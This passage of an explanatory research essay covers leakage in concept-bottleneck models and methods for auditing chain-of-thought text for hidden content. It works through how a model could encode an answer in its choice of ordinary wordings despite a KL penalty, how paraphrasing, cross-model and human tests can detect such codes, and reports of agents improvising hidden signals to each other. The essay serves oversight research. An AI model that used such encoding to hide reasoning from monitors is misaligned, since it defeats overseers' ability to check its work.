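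The researchers reduced this to 51.4% by adding a *monotonic loss*. It picks a random, partly corrected state, corrects one more concept, and penalises any rise in the loss:

L_mono = the average of max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it).

Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78% throughout. Without the monotonic loss, the worst stage raised the average loss by only 0.0054. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the right species lost about half a percent of its probability. But these are averages over the test pictures, and a correction could do far more harm to the prediction for a single picture.

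Harm also increased when the chosen concepts left more of the task unexplained. One explanation is that the classifier learns which residuals go with which concept scores, including wrong scores. A correction changes the score but not the residual, which produces a combination that was rare in training.

### Letting a correction change the residual

Marcou and colleagues update the residual whenever someone corrects a concept. Their model learns how concepts and residual numbers vary together for each picture, using a joint normal distribution. With one concept and one residual number, the rule is

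new residual = old residual + (covariance / concept variance) · (corrected value − predicted value).

If the model predicted a logit of 2 for "black wings" and the correction sets it to −3, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.4, the residual falls by 2.

On CUB with 22 concepts, this model identified 68.2% of the birds before any correction, compared with 47.9% and 49.0% for two sealed models. Accuracy rose above 90% once every concept was correct. But the model still needs the intervention loss, even though it updates the residual. When the residual had 500 numbers instead of the usual 20, corrections hardly changed accuracy without the loss, but worked about as well as before with it. The researchers report average accuracy as corrections accumulate, which could hide the kind of harm that Verghese and colleagues found.

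### Measuring how much an answer relies on the side channel

A model can respond well to corrections and still take much of its answer from the side channel. Debot and Marra (2025) make this point in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* and measure the reliance directly. They run a model twice, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by something that doesn't depend on the picture, such as its average distribution over the training data. The *sidechannel independence score* is the share of answers that stay the same. With 1,000 test pictures, the score has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points by their formula.

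Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid wasn't tested, but its accuracy limits what it could score. If turning off its side channel left it no more accurate than the sealed model, at least 26% of its answers would have to change, so it could score at most 74%.

Debot and Marra also turned the measure into a training penalty on the difference between the two sets of predictions. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even where the task didn't require it. In one task, a model adds two handwritten digits, and the named concepts are the digits. With the penalty, models whose classifier was a neural network solved this task from the concepts alone.

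Linear classifiers couldn't compute the sum of two digits from the concepts alone, because the sum depends on combinations of concepts. As a simpler example, suppose the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is true. No linear rule can express this using the two concepts alone, but one can if the side channel also supplies "the first is true and the second isn't" as an input. Adding concepts wouldn't help here, but a more capable classifier would.

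A model can rely less on the side channel with very little loss of accuracy. For one linear model that judged whether a celebrity looked young, the penalty lowered accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75%. The largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

The score detects information that bypasses the concepts, but not information hidden inside the concept scores, because those remain when the side channel is off. Debot and Marra assume the designer has dealt with that kind of leak separately.

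### Corrections and audits

Much of the disagreement over leakage is about what people want from the concepts. A doctor who corrects a tumour's grade wants a better treatment recommendation. If the correction reliably improves the recommendation, the doctor can accept that the model also uses unnamed details of the scan, and may prefer it to a model that has no leakage but is right far less often. The doctor will rarely check every concept, so the evidence on partial corrections matters.

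An auditor might need to know that the recommendation didn't depend on which hospital made the scan. Useful corrections don't establish this, because a model could respond properly to the grade and still use the hospital. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment, training made even the ordinary network respond to corrections, so an auditor can conclude little from such responses.

Espinosa Zarlenga sets such shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks. That is reasonable when the alternative is an ordinary network, but an auditor may want a bottleneck solely to limit what can influence the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga also replies that even a sealed model can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. This confuses explaining the model's answer with explaining the right answer. When concepts are missing, the concept scores don't fully determine the right answer, but they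 still fully determine the sealed model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

A designer could partly serve both people by running the model with the side channel on and off, and flagging every case where the answers differ. The auditor would then know which answers the named concepts can't reproduce. For a model like the hybrid, that might be a quarter of the answers or more.

The same distinction applies to visible reasoning. Someone who fixes a wrong step to improve the answer is in the doctor's position and may be content to leave the question in view, while someone who reads the reasoning to rule out a hidden motive is in the auditor's position.

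### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an AI company, has built a language model with named concepts and a deliberate side channel. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of writing strictly one after another. Just before the model chooses a token, a concept module splits its final activations into three parts:

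h = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

The known concepts, such as "Risk and Danger", come from a library of more than 33,000 that an automatic system used to label the training text. The model learns the discovered concepts by itself, and these have no names and are about three times as numerous. Each token uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts. The residual is whatever remains.

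Since the last step is linear, the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of contributions from known concepts, discovered concepts and the residual. Known and discovered concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of these contributions, and the residual accounts for the other 12.4%. The 87.6% includes the discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much passes through concepts that have names.

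The percentages also don't show when contributions cancel out. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 4, and the residual adds 1.3. The concepts make up 87% of the total size of these contributions, but the residual supplies more than half of the final score of 2.3.

With the residual in place, the three parts add up to the original activations, so the module blocks nothing. Guide Labs tried removing the residual in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%; guessing would score 25%. The model was also worse at predicting text throughout training, so they kept the residual.

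Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size range from 48.2% to 67.3% and average 57.8%, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The models also differ in data and design, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module. In controlled comparisons of smaller models trained with and without the module, Guide Labs found a small drop in performance that didn't grow with scale. The largest of those runs used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's computation.

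An auditor would also need to know whether a concept's label describes what the concept does in the model. Guide Labs acknowledge that a label can fail to do this. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, and its reported numerical contribution would still be correct. Their training allows this because the labels cover whole passages, so a concept can satisfy its label by being active at any one token. For much of the training, the researchers also replaced some predicted concepts with the labelled ones, partly to prevent leakage, but they phased this out in the final stage. A language model rated how well each concept's favoured tokens matched its label, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. This tests which tokens a concept promotes, but not what else makes it active.

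Steering offers more direct evidence, because researchers change a concept and observe the output. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Steering improved after they trained the model to activate a concept when they injected it and to write words associated with it. But as with the intervention loss, a response the model was trained to give doesn't show that the concept has the same role when nobody intervenes.

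The module is also limited in what it can explain because it acts on the final activations, after the other layers have run. When someone asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of the reply included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These describe the reply's subject and style, but the model might have reached its advice in earlier layers for other reasons. A stronger test would switch off, in ordinary text, named concepts that were left out of the steering training, and check whether the model's advice changed in a way consistent with their labels.

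## Checking the reasoning text for hidden content

A concept model can reveal a bird's beak shape by scoring "black wings" at 0.91 instead of 0.99. A model can't do this in text, because it either writes "the wings are black" or it doesn't. If the designer re-encodes the reasoning before the model answers, only the words are passed on. Text therefore prevents the easiest kind of leak found in concept models, much as rounding the scores does.

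In other ways, hidden information is harder to keep out of text. A model with rounded concepts has to get some of them wrong to pass on extra information, but a model that writes reasoning can do it with only true statements, by choosing which facts to mention, how to word them and in what order. Text also has no fixed list of meanings, so nobody has labels for the true concepts in a page of reasoning, which Makonnen and colleagues' measure of leakage would need.

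### Room for a hidden answer

If a length cap allows enough text for reasoning, that text can also hide an answer. Llama 3.1, the main model in Viteri and colleagues' bottleneck experiments, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Each token can carry at most log₂ 128,256 bits, or about 17, so the 100 tokens allowed for school mathematics can carry at most about 1,700 bits. Readable prose carries far less, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. But even one free yes-or-no choice in every ten tokens would give 10 bits over the 100 tokens, enough to pick out one of 1,024 answers, and a four-option question needs only 2 bits.

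The KL penalty doesn't prevent a hidden answer either. Suppose a model already knows the answer to a four-option question and can word its reasoning in many natural ways. Suppose also that these wordings fall into four groups, one for each option, which the frozen copy would use equally often. If the trained model writes only wordings from the group for its answer, each becomes four times as likely as before. The KL divergence is then ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, which adds 0.14 to the loss at a weight of 0.1. A reader who knows the grouping can raise the probability of the right answer from 1/4 to nearly 1, a gain of up to 1.39 nats, or about ten times the added penalty.

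If the frozen copy would write an odd phrase only once in a million texts, the divergence is 13.8 nats and the penalty is 1.38, which cancels the gain. The penalty therefore discourages strange wording much more than it discourages a biased choice among ordinary wordings.

This illustration ignores the reward standardization used in the actual training, which changes the balance between the gain and the penalty. It also assumes that the model finds the grouping and learns to read it. Viteri and colleagues expect ordinary language to be easier to learn than such a code. They may well be right, but a length cap and a small KL penalty don't guarantee it, so someone has to check the text.

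### Paraphrase the reasoning

An auditor can start by having another model reword the reasoning, then checking whether the original model still reaches its answer. The paraphrase substitutes for the missing concept labels because it should keep the text's meaning. Any information about the answer that is lost in the paraphrase is therefore a possible leak.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, score the effect as

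(ln p′ − ln p) / −(ln p′ + ln p),

where p is the probability of the answer after the original reasoning and p′ is its probability after the paraphrase. Zero means no effect, and −1 means the paraphrase made the answer impossible. The score can exaggerate small changes when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 scores −0.50, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.25 scores only −0.33. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each model's scores with those of the same model before it acquired a fault.

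The test changes the reasoning in one of three ways: paraphrasing it, removing it, or replacing it with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated problem. The table gives the expected effect of each change on the probability of the answer.

| How the model uses its reasoning | Removed | Paraphrased | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its ordinary meaning | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Uses a code in the wording | Falls | Falls | Falls |
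| Uses only the extra computation | Falls | No change | No change |
| Doesn't use it (post-hoc) | No change | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

When the researchers deliberately gave models one of the three faults, each fault showed up most clearly in the test meant for it. But paraphrasing had the most effect early in the training that produced the code, and its effect tended to weaken later. An auditor who tests only the finished model might therefore miss the code.

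The table also shows why paraphrasing isn't enough by itself. A model that uses its reasoning text only as filler, to get extra computation, passes the paraphrase test, and so does a model that uses the text's meaning.

A model can also fail the test without using a hidden code. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the reasoning of nine open models in seven ways, on problems that all nine had solved. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than the other changes, which included planted errors and random characters, though most answers stayed right. Part of the reason seems to be that paraphrasing removes expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in the unaltered reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and 8% in what the models wrote after it. In seven of the nine models,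 reasoning was also 22–62% shorter after a paraphrase. When a paraphraser turns "wait, is that right?" into a confident statement, it removes a plainly worded prompt to check the work.

A fairer test first trains the model on the new wording. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. Both copies wrote their own reasoning when tested, and their accuracy on competition mathematics was nearly the same. Copies trained to write no reasoning, or to count to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the benefit of the reasoning did not come only from extra computation.

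Roger also gives a rough upper limit on how much a code could have contributed. Judging from reading the paraphrases, not from a measurement, he assumes that the paraphraser breaks at least a fifth of any link between the wording and what the model writes next. A code could then account for at most five times the observed gap in accuracy, or about 7 percentage points, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50. On the same assumption, a 5-point gap in a future model would allow for up to 25 points of hidden help, and Roger writes that a gap of that size would make him very concerned.

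In 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, with 9,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser. Accuracy was again very similar. Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning. The reasoning came from an earlier version of the model that had already been through most of its reinforcement learning.

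*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that equal accuracy could mean either that there was no code or that the code survived the paraphrase and passed to the retrained model. Roger accepts that a code would survive if the paraphraser always replaced a given wording with the same alternative. He reduced this risk by sampling the paraphrases at random.

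A code in the meaning of the text is harder to remove by paraphrasing. A model might signal an answer by its choice of worked example, and any good paraphrase would keep the example. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, the Redwood researchers suggest a more aggressive paraphraser that also replaces unexplained content. If a 20-digit number in the reasoning doesn't follow from anything else, the paraphraser could substitute a random one. They also recommend paraphrasing every few steps while the model reasons. If the paraphraser sees only the finished text, the model could have already carried out hidden steps and stated the result in plain words, which the paraphrase would preserve.

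Running such a paraphraser in normal use would take a lot of extra computation, because the model would have to recompute its cache after each rewrite. The Redwood researchers think it could still be worthwhile for important security applications. They add that auditors should sometimes read the original reasoning too, since a paraphraser might delete an incriminating remark that the model didn't need for its answer.

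Developers should also add the paraphraser only after training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) recommends this because a model trained with a paraphraser might learn codes that survive paraphrasing. If a model trained without one still develops a code, developers could train with one paraphraser and use a very different one afterwards.

Average accuracy can't reveal a code that a model uses only rarely. The Redwood researchers expect paraphrasing to be more useful against sabotage that a model has to repeat many times, because auditors could then compare a sample of its work with and without the paraphraser.

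### Give the reasoning to a different model

As Viteri and colleagues did with Llama, an auditor can look for a private code by checking whether other models can use the reasoning.

Von Recum and colleagues tried something similar with ordinary reasoning models. They altered a model's reasoning 30% of the way through, then had the same model or a different one continue it. They counted a problem as solved if at least five of eight attempts were right.

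| Reasoning begun by | Continued by DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Continued by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 65.3% | 97.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.1% | 99.3% |

The outcome depended almost entirely on which model continued the reasoning. The small model did no better with its own reasoning than with the large model's, so there is no sign that it relied on a code only it could read. But this is weak evidence, because the models could still see the question and could have solved the problem without using the reasoning. A proper audit would hide the question, delete any stated answer, and measure how often the second model answers correctly without any reasoning, to allow for guessing.

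This check misses any code that both models can read. Models from one developer, or models that learned from each other's reasoning, may share habits of wording. A paraphraser might also preserve a code it shares with the model that wrote the reasoning. Roger and Anthropic both used one Claude model to paraphrase another, although Roger would be very surprised if the older model could recognise and preserve the newer one's code. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and got similar scores with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which makes it less likely that their results depend on the choice of paraphraser.

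The second model may fail because it is weaker or unfamiliar with the style, rather than because the reasoning contains a code. Testing several models of different ability would help to tell these causes apart.

### Find where the answer first appears

Reasoning can also state the answer before the steps that would be needed to produce it. Viteri and colleagues quote an example in which Llama, before training, began with "Sum = 76 + 90 + 92 + ..." and went straight to 2314, a wrong total. After training, the model wrote out each addition.

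To check the reasoning text for hidden content, an auditor can find where the final answer first appears, cut the text off just before it, and ask another model to continue without seeing the question. A capable model should be able to supply the answer if the earlier steps support it. If they don't, the original model got the answer from something other than those steps.

A model may guess first and then check the guess honestly, so an early answer isn't always a fault. Changing one of the later steps would show whether the check affects the final answer. Scalena and colleagues' results suggest that it often doesn't.

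A model can also settle on an answer before it starts writing but not state it until the last line. The steps then appear in the right order, but the reasoning is still post hoc, and this check misses it. Removing the reasoning is a better test here. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it gave the clearest signal for the model that reasoned post hoc, whose answer hardly depended on whether the reasoning was there. Probes like those of Cox and colleagues can also test whether the answer is already present in the activations before the model starts to write.

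### Have people follow the steps

Visible reasoning is meant for people to read, so the audit should include people. Readers could get the reasoning without the question or the stated answer, mark any step that doesn't follow, and work out the answer themselves. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly from this text and people answer 55. The difference may come from knowledge the readers lack, or from something in the text that only the model can use. Repeating the test with experts would help distinguish these explanations.

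This is the least developed part of the audit. Viteri and colleagues leave direct studies with people to future work. Anthropic based its conclusion that Mythos Preview's reasoning is probably understandable on the accuracy of retrained models, not on people's attempts to follow it. Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand, but only to confirm that the meaning was the same.

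People would also miss the code in the earlier calculation. The frozen copy might have written any of the texts, and their steps would follow logically. The signal would lie only in which wordings the model uses with which answers. Readers also might not notice that the model wrote a valid argument after settling on its answer.

### Whether hidden content arises in ordinary training

Researchers have trained models to hide information in ordinary-looking text. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes hiding a message the model already has from working through a problem in hidden form. Models learn to hide messages much more easily than they learn to reason in hidden form, and the researchers know of no earlier demonstration of such hidden reasoning.

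With a text bottleneck, a hidden answer is a more realistic worry than hidden working, which is much harder to learn. If the model can find the answer without writing out steps, it only has to learn a way to encode that answer in the text. A model that needs written steps would have to hide those steps too, because it has no answer to encode until it has worked through them.

Neither Roger nor Anthropic found evidence that hidden content contributed much to accuracy in models with ordinary training. Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning* (2025) judged it highly unlikely that models of the time would develop hidden reasoning without deliberate training, but it based this on experiments that used far less computation than training a commercial model does. However, agents in *Despite Instructions* (2026) improvised hidden signals in messages to one another, though not in their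 reasoning, and paraphrasing weakened the signals but did not eliminate them.

The evidence on reasoning is also narrow. Both retraining experiments used mathematics, where a model has no obvious motive to conceal anything. Mythos Preview is no longer Anthropic's newest model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no section that repeats the test. The card does describe Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what their reasoning contains, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

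Roger's reasoning samples also came from a model with plenty of room to write. He would like to see the experiment repeated with less room, which might encourage hidden codes. Viteri and colleagues' models would be good to test first because their reasoning has tight length caps. So far the researchers have checked this reasoning by damaging it and by giving it to other models, but not by paraphrasing it.
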